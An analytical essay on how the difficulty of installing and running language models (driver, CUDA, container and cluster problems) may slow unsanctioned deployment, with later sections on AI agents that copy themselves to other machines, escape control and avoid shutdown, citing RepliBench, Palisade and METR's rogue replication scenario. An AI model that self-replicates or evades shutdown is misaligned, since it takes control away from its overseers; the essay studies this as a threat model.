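# Engineering friction in machine-learning infrastructure as an accidental safety margin

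## What has to work before a model runs on a new machine

Engineering friction in machine learning is the skilled work, time and failed attempts it takes to make a model run or train on a given machine. It doesn't include the effort of getting the model, the machine or permission to use them. A large language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers produced by training. To run the model, a program has to load the file and a chip has to do the arithmetic. The program relies on layers of software from several suppliers to use the chip, and the versions must be compatible.

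Engineers mostly regard the work of getting a model to run on a new machine as a nuisance. The work may also slow down unsanctioned deployment and training, in which people or programs run or train a model illegally or without permission from whoever controls the model or the computers. If so, it forms an accidental safety margin, meaning protection that comes from a difficulty nobody built or maintains as a safeguard. People disagree about how large the margin is and whether any of it remains, because tools that make the work easier for honest engineers also make it easier for everyone else.

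*Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides the components into layers. From bottom to top, these are the chip, the operating system, the drivers and programming language, the libraries, and the user's own application. A newcomer with a weights file has to get every layer working before the model can run.

### Chip and memory

Running a trained model to get outputs, or inference, usually takes place on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. For good speed the weights have to fit in the GPU's own memory, and the space they need follows from a short sum:

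bytes of memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights file. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. Storing the parameters with fewer bits is called quantization, and at 4 bits each they take 13.5 GB. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* lists similar sizes for the company's own 27-billion-parameter model, 54 GB at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits. The small excess at 4 bits probably comes from the scaling factors that quantized files also contain. The 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB gaming card, while the 16-bit version needs a data-centre card or several smaller ones.

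Besides the model's weights, memory must hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token (a word or part of a word) so that the program need not compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. UVA Research Computing, the University of Virginia's computing centre, lists the memory needed for both weights and cache in *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*. For the 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, the cache takes 5.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and 176 GB at 128,000, which brings the total at the longer length to 241 GB. The centre's figures for the weights are 20% higher than the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, presumably to allow for overhead. At 4 bits, the centre's *GPU Memory Requirements* gives totals of 17.6 GB at 4,000 tokens and 61 GB at 128,000. A model that fits in memory during a brief test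 can therefore run out of it on a long document.

Temporary working buffers take space too. Charles Senges (2026), in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, describes fitting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model, onto a single 96 GB card that cost about €9,000. The weights took roughly 60 GB. Separate caches for four users left the card almost full, so Senges cut each user's maximum text length from 131,072 tokens to 126,000 to keep 2 GB free.

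If running the model takes more memory than the GPUs have, the program stops with an out-of-memory error. This failure is one of the easier ones to diagnose because the cause is in the error message. In *Deployment and Inference*, Harvard's Kempner Institute advises users of its cluster to reduce the maximum text length, send fewer requests at once or quantize the cache before asking for more GPUs.

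A card with enough memory can still be too new for the software. A September 2025 forum post, *vLLM on RTX5090*, reported that no official release of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, supported Nvidia's latest generation of chips. The poster got vLLM running by compiling it from source against a test version of another library.

### Driver and CUDA

The driver is the software the operating system uses to control the chip. On Nvidia hardware, most machine-learning code reaches the driver through CUDA, Nvidia's software layer for programming its GPUs, and the CUDA and driver versions must be compatible. According to Nvidia's *Minor Version Compatibility*, programs built with any release of CUDA 12 need driver 525 or later, and those built with CUDA 13 need 580 or later.

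Suppose a user installs a library compiled for CUDA 13 on a machine with driver 550. The card and driver both work, and Nvidia's status tool lists the GPU, but the library stops with only an "initialization error". The compiled library is incompatible with the installed driver, and the fix is to change one of them. Changing the driver usually requires administrator rights, which a guest on someone else's machine may not have. *CUDA Compatibility* explains that Nvidia offers an add-on package that lets newer programs run on older drivers, but only on some platforms and GPUs.

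Even a driver that meets the published minimum version can still fail. Some programs contain PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates for the chip at run time, and Nvidia warns that these programs will not work on older drivers even within the same CUDA family. In the forum thread *Minimum Required Driver Version for cuda 12.6*, a user with driver 535, well above the stated minimum, reports that two consumer cards failed with the message "forward compatibility attempted on non supported HW".

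Containers package a program with its libraries but share the host's driver, so the host still needs a compatible one. Nvidia's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the message that appears when the host's driver is too old: "This container was built for NVIDIA driver Release 450.51 or later". Nvidia's May 2026 package, *vLLM Release 26.05*, supplies matched versions of vLLM, PyTorch and several supporting libraries, but it still requires a compatible driver on the host.

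Error messages at this level can be much less helpful. After Senges disabled the loading of new kernel modules, a common way to harden a Linux server, CUDA would not start and gave only the message "unknown error". Senges traced the program's system calls and found that CUDA was trying to load a module called nvidia-uvm, which manages memory shared between the processor and the GPU. CUDA needed the module even though the planned set-up did not use that feature.

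Other makers have their own equivalents of CUDA, such as AMD's ROCm and Apple's Metal, and some programs use a cross-vendor standard called Vulkan. These bring their own failures. vLLM's *GPU* installation guide notes that its ready-made ROCm builds exist only for Python 3.12. With any other version, the installer silently fetches the Nvidia build, which then fails on the AMD chip because it cannot open a file named libcudart.so. A user in the thread *How can I use vllm with cuda 12.9* met nearly the same message on a CUDA machine, where the installed build expected CUDA 13. The message alone does not show whether the fix is a build for a different maker's chips or one for an older CUDA.

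### Compiled libraries and Python packages

Most people write machine-learning code in Python, but Python is too slow for the heavy arithmetic. Libraries such as PyTorch, the most common framework for building and running models, pass that work to compiled code. Pieces of compiled code work together only if they agree on details such as function names and the layout of data in memory, which programmers call the application binary interface. According to its developers, vLLM's compiled parts are incompatible with versions of CUDA and PyTorch other than those they were built for, and even with the same version of PyTorch if it was built with different settings. They recommend a fresh environment for every installation. Anyone who must keep an existing PyTorch has to compile vLLM from source.

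A mismatch here often shows up as an "undefined symbol" error, meaning that one compiled file calls a function that another does not contain under that name. *[GB10] vLLM + DeepSeek-R1-32B on Blackwell aarch64*, a forum post, describes two of these errors on one machine. One came from Nvidia's communication library and was fixed by a setting that forced the system to load a different copy. The other appeared only when vLLM started, after an apparently successful build.

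A program can also fail on a machine where the GPU is visible. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents (language models that can run commands and act on the results) could install research code on machines with Nvidia cards. One project depends on a library called mmcv. The library imports without error, so a shallow check passes, but the training program needs a compiled extension, mmcv._ext, that must match the installed PyTorch and CUDA. Two of the agents each installed more than 11 GB of software and confirmed that PyTorch could reach the GPU, then failed because the extension was missing. They needed to build or choose the right version of mmcv, and installing more packages would not have helped.

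Sometimes an installation finishes without errors but installs the wrong package. In *vLLM and PyTorch Work Together to Improve the Developer Experience on aarch64*, Kaichao You recalls trying to install vLLM at a hackathon in October 2024 on a GH200, an Nvidia system with an Arm processor. It should have taken five minutes but took much of the day. The standard command had installed a version of PyTorch without GPU support, because the default package index held no other version for that type of processor, and the program then found no GPU. Even after a user installed the right version, installing another package could silently replace it with the wrong one. PyTorch 2.11 fixed the problem in 2026. A fix like this removes one source of friction for everyone at once, but new chips and new releases bring others.

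### The inference server

An inference server is a program that loads a model's weights and answers requests over a network. vLLM is one, and llama.cpp, which runs on many kinds of hardware, includes another. The server has to be compatible with all the hardware and software beneath it and support the model's architecture.

Failures typically follow an upgrade. vLLM relies on FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines with its own precompiled files, and according to the vLLM developers, the library will not import if those files belong to another version. If the files are missing, the server compiles replacements at startup, which can add several minutes on recent GPUs, and a newcomer may well mistake the silence for a crash. Real crashes can be hard to locate because the server replays recorded sequences of GPU operations, and the error trace may point only to the replay as a whole. The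 vLLM troubleshooting advice is to turn off the recording and rerun the program to find the operation that failed.

Some installations are straightforward. Senges got from a bare Debian system to a first answer with a few dozen lines of commands, which installed the driver and CUDA, downloaded three model files, compiled llama.cpp and started it. Senges called this "easy enough" and spent most of the effort on isolating the server afterwards. But Senges was an experienced systems engineer with one new card, full control of the machine and a model chosen to fit it.

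### Shared clusters

Universities and companies keep their larger machines in clusters, where a scheduler queues jobs and assigns them to computers. Users have to request the right kind and number of GPUs, and a poor request may produce no error. At the Kempner Institute, different sections of the cluster have different GPUs, which handle low-precision numbers differently. Staff there advise users to keep a job's GPUs on one computer where possible, because the links inside a computer are much faster than the network between computers. A job spread over several computers may still run, but slowly. Storage problems are easier to notice, since a download of 54 GB, for example, can exceed the quota on a user's home directory and stop partway with a message about disk space.

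Network settings are the worst of the three. When a model is too large for one computer, the copies of the server on each machine must connect to one another and exchange data constantly. On a computer with several network connections, the program may pick the wrong address, which can make it hang, according to *Debugging Tips* for nm-vllm, a variant of vLLM. The user has to specify the right connection by hand. One command in vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B* recipe, for running a model across machines, names the same connection in six settings. On some machines with many GPUs, a background service must also be running before the GPUs can communicate, as Red Hat explains in *CUDA accelerator errors*.

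A model can fail to run across two machines even when the hardware is identical or officially supported. A user in *NCCL error across 2 machines 2x4GPUs need advice* could run models on one computer with four GPUs but not across two identical ones. Another, in *NCCL all-reduce deadlock on dual DGX Spark after successful channel establishment*, linked two of Nvidia's small computers using Nvidia's own instructions and cable, but the program hung under two different inference servers. These forum posts show what can go wrong but not how often, since people whose installation worked have little reason to post.

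Better evidence on the pattern of failures comes from Huang and colleagues, who read through thousands of programmers' questions and bug reports and found 446 faults caused by the components a project depends on. Conflicts between components, rather than defects in a single one, caused 79.8% of them. The initial set-up introduced 90.8% of the faults, but only 37.7% were noticed at that stage, and more than half appeared later, while people were writing their programs. In 50.9% of cases the symptom appeared in a different component from the cause, as when a fault in CUDA produced an error in TensorFlow, another machine-learning framework. The fix was usually simple once someone had found the cause, and 70% of fixes involved changing a version number, so the skill lies largely in working out which layer is at fault. The researchers kept only reports that mentioned version numbers, which probably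 inflates the share of version conflicts. Their material also dates from about 2021 and earlier, when TensorFlow was more dominant than it is now, though the later cases look much the same.

### Weights, hardware and a working set-up

Anyone who wants to run a model without permission faces three barriers. The first is access to the weights, which a company may guard closely or publish for free download. The second is access to hardware. *Inference cost*, a guide by Modular, which sells inference software, puts the rental price of a server with eight H100 GPUs at about $47.76 an hour as of October 2026, or roughly $34,900 a month. The third is engineering friction, the work described above. Modular's staff write that the necessary skills "rarely come together in one person", though the company has reason to stress the difficulty because it sells a way around the work.

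The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(weights) × P(hardware | weights) × P(working set-up | both)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the chance of finding suitable hardware for someone who already has the weights, and the third is the chance of getting the model to run for someone who has both. Engineering friction affects only the third term, so removing it raises the product most when the other barriers are low. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three terms, the product is 0.02, and removing all friction raises the third term to 1 and the product to 0.05. For an open-weight model, the first term is already 1, so the same change raises the product from 0.2 to 0.5.

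The conditions in the formula matter because the barriers are not independent. A group able to steal well-guarded weights probably also has money for hardware and members who can install software, so its third term will be higher than an average programmer's. Lowering one barrier can also raise another. Quantization, for example, lets a model fit on cheaper hardware but adds a step to the set-up.

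*RepliBench*, a set of tests for AI agents by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly divides self-replication into four parts: acquiring resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. In self-replication, an agent sets up a working copy of a model and its agent program on another machine. The agent meets most of the friction when replicating onto new computers.

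### Who meets the friction, and what it can do

Discussions of unsanctioned use involve four kinds of actor, and the third barrier is harder for some than for others. Someone who steals weights may have a file made for a company's private software, and would then have to find or write a program that can load it. Someone misusing an open-weight model has a much easier start, because they can use public instructions and ready-made programs and choose a model that suits their hardware.

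An insider who uses an employer's cluster for a forbidden purpose finds the drivers installed, the network configured and, often, instructions written. The Kempner Institute maintains tested recipes for running models of up to 671 billion parameters on its machines. GRICAD, a computing centre in Grenoble, offers its users a tutorial, *Start an LLM on the clusters thanks to Ollama*, on a tool that downloads and runs models. This help is meant for legitimate users, but it lowers the third barrier for anyone with an account.

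The last actor is an AI agent that copies itself to another machine or starts its own jobs on its developer's computers. Palisade Research has demonstrated self-copying in test networks, where agents broke into vulnerable machines and installed an inference server on them. An agent inside its developer's cluster is in much the same position as an insider, while one that has broken into a stranger's server has to work with whatever driver and disk space the server has.

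Friction can stop an attempt if the actor gives up, or lacks a skill or administrator rights that more tries won't supply. It can also just delay the attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.2, that is 89% after ten tries. Real tries are less independent than this, since a driver that is too old fails every time, but a low success rate on a single try may still do little to stop a patient actor. Delay protects only if somebody uses the time, for instance to discover the theft or shut off an account.

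Finally, friction can make an attempt noticeable. Failed installations leave crashed jobs, large downloads and odd entries in system logs. If a defender has a 5% chance of spotting each failure, the chance of missing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This only helps if the defender can monitor the machine. A company may see the traces left by an insider or an agent on its own cluster, but a thief or misuser on private hardware can fail any number of times unnoticed.

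## The view that engineering friction is a real safety margin

A developer's engineers keep its drivers, libraries and networks working together, and someone who takes a model's weights usually leaves all of that behind. The case for treating engineering friction as a real safety margin starts there. It has four premises:

1. Someone acting without permission lacks the maintained environment in which the developer built the model.
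2. Rebuilding that environment takes knowledge that nobody has fully written down.
3. Few people have the knowledge.
4. Delay and repeated failure give others time to notice and respond.

If all four are true, many attempts will fail and defenders will catch some of the rest. Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print. Its parts come mostly from engineers complaining about their tools and researchers who study how technology spreads, few of whom had this conclusion in mind.

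### Who holds each premise

Engineers who run large clusters give the best support for the claim about maintained environments. Lockwood, in *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters*, says Meta checks the health of its computers every five minutes and connects the checks to the scheduler that assigns jobs. Meta can do this fairly easily because its researchers and facilities are part of the same company. Lockwood expects AI labs that depend on another company's machines to find it harder, and someone secretly training a model on rented computers would presumably find it harder still.

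Murphy and Underwood give an example of unwritten knowledge in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), where they write that "ad-hoc, proprietary approaches dominate" when companies try to spread requests efficiently across their expensive chips. They regard this as a failing and would like the industry to share its methods. But this is a problem for companies with many customers, which lose money on every idle GPU. A thief who wants one working copy of a model can leave chips idle and ignore most of this problem.

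Cottier (2022), in *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, quantified the claim that few people have the knowledge. He estimated that about 5,000 people in the world could run BLOOM, a freely downloadable model with 176 billion parameters, on a server they had rented themselves. His 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 45,000, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess. He had not tried to run the model, and had lowered an earlier estimate after an objection from someone at an AI lab who was not a machine-learning practitioner. He later wondered whether running it might be "basically plug-and-play" for anyone with a suitable server.

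Cottier also concluded that running a model is much easier than training one and harder to control, and he advised people in AI governance to focus on training. He comes closest to the full argument that engineering friction is a safety margin, but only for training.

The evidence that difficulty gives outsiders time to notice a project comes mainly from nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), University of Edinburgh social scientists MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence followed South Africa's small, covert weapons programme in reasonable detail. But outsiders can watch a weapons programme's buildings and imports, which a person installing software on a private server does not have.

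### How long it took to reproduce GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It published a description of the model but not the weights or training software. Anyone who wanted direct access to an equivalent had to train one, so the next two years give some idea of how long engineering friction can delay capable organisations.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3, though its researchers had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared. Naver was the first other company to announce a comparable model, HyperClova, a year after GPT-3. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but reached only 20 billion parameters.

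Engineering friction explains only part of the twenty-three months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Cottier estimated that the OPT-175B project took a core team of 11 people 78 days, about a ninth of that time. Another four months passed between the end of training and publication. Meta was not trying to copy GPT-3 during the roughly sixteen months before the project began. Its engineers were gaining experience on other models in that period, though, and some of that practice should count as friction too. Cottier later accepted that OPT-175B was very likely well below GPT-3 in overall ability.

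Cottier thought access to computing power was the largest obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries, with a 90% confidence interval from 64% to 98%. He acknowledged that salaries understate how hard it is to find people who have done this before. Only AI labs with teams of ten or more had produced such a model, with the possible exception of BLOOM, a collaboration of many outside researchers. One researcher told him that universities struggled most with hiring engineers to write the software. But EleutherAI's main problem was a shortage of GPUs. Its lead contributor thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the group already had the necessary talent.

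Toby Shevlane, whose 2022 thesis examined the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3, also stressed the cost of computing, which OpenAI had expected to stop bad actors from recreating the models. Skill mattered less after Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training language models across many GPUs. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high school student could do it. In April 2021, Nvidia researchers and their collaborators described how to extend the method to thousands of GPUs, so OpenAI's private training software had a public substitute within eleven months of GPT-3's publication. Meta then used the code for OPT-175B.

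### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta's team gave an unusually frank account of the work in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) and released their logbook along with the code. They trained the model on 992 GPUs over about two months, and hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the computers to find the faulty ones, set those aside and resumed from the last saved copy. They took more than 100 computers out of service and estimated that the program had also restarted automatically at least 70 times. Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B* that the job ran for only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time.

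The run was also unstable. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error and should fall during training, sometimes rose out of control. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights.

The team used two signals to choose which copy to restart from. The program multiplied very small numbers by a "loss scalar" so that they would not vanish in low-precision arithmetic, and the team noticed that when the loss diverged, this scalar tended to fall sharply towards zero and values in the model's final layer spiked. They therefore restarted from points where the scalar was at least 1 and after which those values would trend downward. They also lowered the cap on the size of the gradients, which determine each update, from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched to a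 simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back.

The margin argument relies on this kind of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from the published description of GPT-3 but still had to discover these fixes during the run. Once they released the logbook, later teams could read about them. By August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) was teaching practical rules from real runs on the Aurora and Polaris supercomputers, including how to handle failures and restart automatically. A newcomer still has to work out which fault has occurred, but has far more guidance than Meta's engineers had.

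### Settings scattered across discussions

Running a finished model takes far less work, but some of the knowledge it requires is still hard to find. In the blog post *Open weights are not open source*, a programmer describes trying to run Google's Gemma 4 with small add-on models that speed it up by predicting several tokens ahead. The standard version of llama.cpp did not recognise the add-ons, so the programmer had to find an unmerged experimental branch of a modified version. A calibration tool then crashed on that branch, and skipping the calibration made the compressed model noticeably worse.

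Neither Google's description of the model nor the software's instructions mentioned any of this. The programmer writes that the settings that determine whether a model is usable "live in PR descriptions and Discord screenshots", meaning notes attached to proposed code changes and pictures of chat messages. Most people give up partway through and go back to paying for a hosted model.

This example supports the margin view less than it seems to. The add-ons only make Gemma 4 faster, so anyone content with a slower model can leave them out. The programmer had also uploaded a finished version for others to download. Only about four such versions were available at the time, but most users need just one that works. The programmer had promised to publish the exact steps as well.

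### Tacit knowledge in weapons and biology

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the most careful argument that written instructions are not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be, so people cannot pass it on by impersonal means alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world would partly lose the ability if one generation of designers failed to train the next.

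*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the historical evidence. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Within three years the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, and the Soviets took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and computer programs, but had no working weapon by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

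MacKenzie and Spinardi add several qualifications. Nearly every country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Iraq had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981. Some of the weapons designers they interviewed may have stressed the need for judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Every later programme also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work, much as companies that followed OpenAI knew that a model of GPT-3's size was worth building.

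A weapons programme also needs more than tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project among the other requirements. Training a frontier model has roughly similar requirements, but running one that somebody else has trained has far fewer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what beginners can do with good written advice. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants received no protocols or training on the equipment. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the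 three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

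The low completion rates fit the margin view, since most novices did not complete the work despite having access to a great deal of written advice. The results for individual tasks fit it less well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the group without AI managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the AI models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Wrong information is a gap in explicit knowledge, which better models can fill. Engineering friction also consists largely of setting things up, and the trial left out the biological equivalent because the researchers had equipped and stocked the laboratory beforehand.

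### Copying a working recipe

The main objection to the comparison follows from MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which counts anything a computer file can hold as explicit knowledge. Each person who wants to grow cells has to learn through practice, but a working software set-up can be saved as a container or a list of commands, and the next person to use it needs little of the first person's skill. Even a fix that took days to find may be just a changed version number.

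This can matter a lot when many people want to do the same thing. Suppose a task takes h hours to work out. If n people each work it out alone, they spend n × h hours in total. If one person writes a recipe that each of the others can follow in c hours, the total is h + (n − 1) × c. For example, if h is 100, c is 1 and n is 50 (all invented values), the total falls from 5,000 hours to 149. The recipe's author may be an honest engineer who never learns who else used it.

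Cottier made much the same point in 2022. He thought that if a model's weights became public, through theft or otherwise, someone would very likely build and share a convenient way to run it. The number of experts then matters much less, because only one has to be willing to do this.

MacKenzie considered a similar objection about machines that do what a skilled person once did by hand, and answered that Iraq had bought many such machines but still lacked people who could use them well. That answer applies poorly to software, because Iraqi engineers had to operate their furnaces, whereas an installation script runs its steps automatically.

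A better reply is that a new chip, or a new release of the driver, libraries or model, can break a recipe. The Gemma 4 set-up, for example, depended on an unfinished branch that its developers could change at any time. Over the long run, an actor needs to be able to repair recipes, which is closer to the skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

This is a fair reply for anyone who has to keep up with new models or hardware. But friction does little to stop someone who leaves their whole setup unchanged, because an old model in an old container on an old driver can keep working as long as the machine does. Machine learning also has nothing like the shortage of practitioners that worried MacKenzie and Spinardi, who counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers in the United States, a number that was falling fast. Thousands of engineers repair machine-learning software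 as part of their jobs, and many publish what they find. For public models, the protection therefore mostly lasts from a new release until someone posts working instructions.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest when someone steals a leading company's weights. The model may depend on private software and need many machines at once, and a thief trying to stay hidden cannot ask for help publicly. Still, an intruder who can reach the weights may be able to copy the code too, and an intelligence service can hire engineers. Meta's team of 11 needed an estimated 78 days to prepare and train a very large model, so a competent group with hardware should be able to get a finished one running faster. The delay is probably weeks, or a few months if things go badly, and it helps the company only if somebody has noticed the theft.

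Very little of the argument applies to people who misuse open-weight models, because they can follow public recipes and nobody is watching them. Friction may keep them from the newest models for a while, and it will discourage some of them, perhaps a fair number, but probably not the most determined.

An insider already has the maintained environment and works alongside people who know how to use it, so friction is a safeguard only because it raises the chance of detection. Detection is more likely for training than for running a model. A job that used hundreds of GPUs and needed 35 manual restarts in two months would be hard to hide from the people who maintain the cluster, if they check what each job is for.

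The same goes for an AI agent on its developer's cluster. An agent that copies itself to a stranger's machine loses the maintained environment. But the scarcity of human experts does not slow it down, because every copy has the same skills as the original. Friction protects against such an agent only insofar as it is bad at installing and repairing software.

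## The view that standard tools have already removed most of it

The opposing view is that other people have already done most of the installing and repairing. Volunteers and companies package working set-ups for honest users, and people who steal or misuse models can download the same packages. On this view, someone who has the weights and suitable hardware would need perhaps an afternoon to get the model running, even if they know little about drivers.

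### The obstacles that people list

Few people argue for this view directly. More often, writers list the obstacles to unsanctioned use and leave out engineering friction. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its scenario, AI agents escape human control, earn money, acquire computers, copy themselves onto them and avoid being shut down. The main obstacles METR considered were earning enough money, buying GPUs without a legal identity and hiding from the authorities. It found none of these decisive, and it did not list the difficulty of getting a model to run among them.

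METR may have taken this step for granted, since an agent that can run a fraud business and set up shell companies can presumably install a driver. The omission is therefore weak evidence of how hard the work is for a less capable agent or an ordinary person.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also leaves out engineering friction. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. They include chip smuggling, more efficient training and the release of a dangerous model, but not software that becomes easier to install. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB. If a dangerous model became public and could run on a small, unmonitored cluster, stopping people from running it could be "effectively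 impossible". Barnett proposes tracking the chips and, above all, not training such a model. The paper discusses scarce skill only in relation to research. Barnett thinks few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed.

Engineers come closer to stating the view outright. In *HoliBench*, Chakrabarti, Sharma and Xiong (2026) present a toolkit for comparing models on different devices. They write that the question is "no longer whether foundation models can run at the edge" but which model, software, compression and device to choose. "The edge" here means small devices such as single-board computers, which run models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 432*, Clark still calls running open-weight models "non-trivial", though the main concern there is how much computing power the large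 ones need.

### Containers and the host's driver

Containers remove most of the version matching described earlier. The one in Nvidia's *vLLM Release 25.12* holds CUDA, PyTorch, vLLM and four supporting libraries, in versions that Nvidia has matched. A user who downloads it chooses one version instead of seven. Since conflicts between components caused about four-fifths of the faults that Huang and colleagues found, containers should prevent a large share of them, though not conflicts between a container and the machine it runs on.

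A container can't use a GPU by itself, because the host's operating system controls the chip, so Nvidia's container toolkit connects the two. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains that the toolkit runs after the system has created the container but before the container starts. It reads the container's settings to see which GPUs the user wants, then adds those devices and the files needed to use them. The host must already have a driver, but Nvidia (2025) says it doesn't need the CUDA toolkit.

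If the host's driver is too old for the container, Nvidia's add-on compatibility package can sometimes supply newer driver libraries. Nvidia's *Forward Compatibility* restricts the package to data-centre GPUs, certain RTX cards and Jetson boards, which excludes most gaming cards. The rules are also hard to guess. The package for CUDA 13.5 works with drivers 535 and 580 but not with 570 or 590, so a machine with an older driver may run a program that a machine with a newer one can't. After installing the package, the user must also tell the system where to find it.

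People still ran into these limits in 2026. Neutree's *vLLM v0.24.0 reports "NVIDIA driver too old" during startup* describes a container that already includes the compatibility library. If the host has an old version of the container toolkit, or the right setting is not enabled, the program loads the host's older library instead and stops. In the forum thread *vLLM v0.15.1 failing when deployed in AWS*, the official vLLM container failed on a rented cloud machine with error 803, which means the driver and CUDA libraries don't match. A reply called this a known problem with that release on newer drivers, so even a recent driver may not prevent the error.

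The usual remedy is to try another container. In *Vllm:26.04-py3*, a user's small Nvidia computer had driver 580, but the container needed 595, which the computer's own update tool didn't offer. The suggested workaround was an older container. Switching is fairly easy because each container is a download, but an older one may not support the newest models. Guests who can't upgrade the driver can still try different containers if they have permission to start them.

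The toolkit is also one more component that can fail. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, version 1.20.1 fixed a fault that stopped GPU containers from starting when the machine booted. Version 1.17.7 had introduced failures for some users, and Nvidia advised them to go back to 1.17.6. Recent versions automate more of the work, for example by choosing the compatibility library only when it suits the installed driver. Friction at this level is therefore shrinking, but somewhat unevenly.

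### One command and a common request format

Inference servers remove the need to write code for each model. The Kempner Institute shows its users a three-word command, "vllm serve" followed by the model's name, that loads the model and starts answering requests. Its staff advise against writing custom text-generation code for anything beyond a quick test. The server already handles the difficult parts, such as adding new requests while earlier ones are running and storing the KV cache in small blocks so that little memory is wasted.

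The server accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses for its own models, and many other programs support this format. A chat program or agent written for a commercial service can therefore switch to a private copy of an open-weight model by changing the address and model name. If a model replicates itself, the agent program doesn't need rewriting for the new copy.

Servers still have many settings. Tom Kraljevic of H2O.ai, a company that installs models on customers' own machines, said in an interview with McHugh (2025, *Distributing AI Models into Self-Hosted Environments*) that vLLM had so many things to adjust that it was "almost like its own whole operating system". The defaults are often good enough for one user with memory to spare. The settings matter more when memory is tight or many people share the server.

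DeepSeek's V4 models show how much work a single command can hide. The Chinese company released them on 24 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both use an unusual form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Some layers compress their cache by a factor of 4 and others by 128, while the most recent 128 tokens stay uncompressed.

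The vLLM team had to fit these different caches into the same memory without leaving gaps. They measured every layer's storage in units of 256 original tokens, which become 64 compressed entries in one kind of layer and two in the other. They then adjusted the sizes so that all the caches fitted into memory blocks of three standard sizes. They also combined many small GPU operations into larger ones, because starting each one separately wasted time.

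The user sees none of this. The vLLM team published a command that downloads a container and starts V4-Pro on a computer with eight Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs. Eleven settings follow the model's name, and the user can copy them without understanding them. To run V4-Flash on four GPUs instead, the user changes the model's name and one number.

### How soon new models work

The previous section concluded that friction protects a public model mostly until someone posts working instructions. For V4, that took about a day at most. SGLang, another widely used inference server, supported both models from launch, according to *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), published on 25 April by SGLang's non-profit host, LMSYS.

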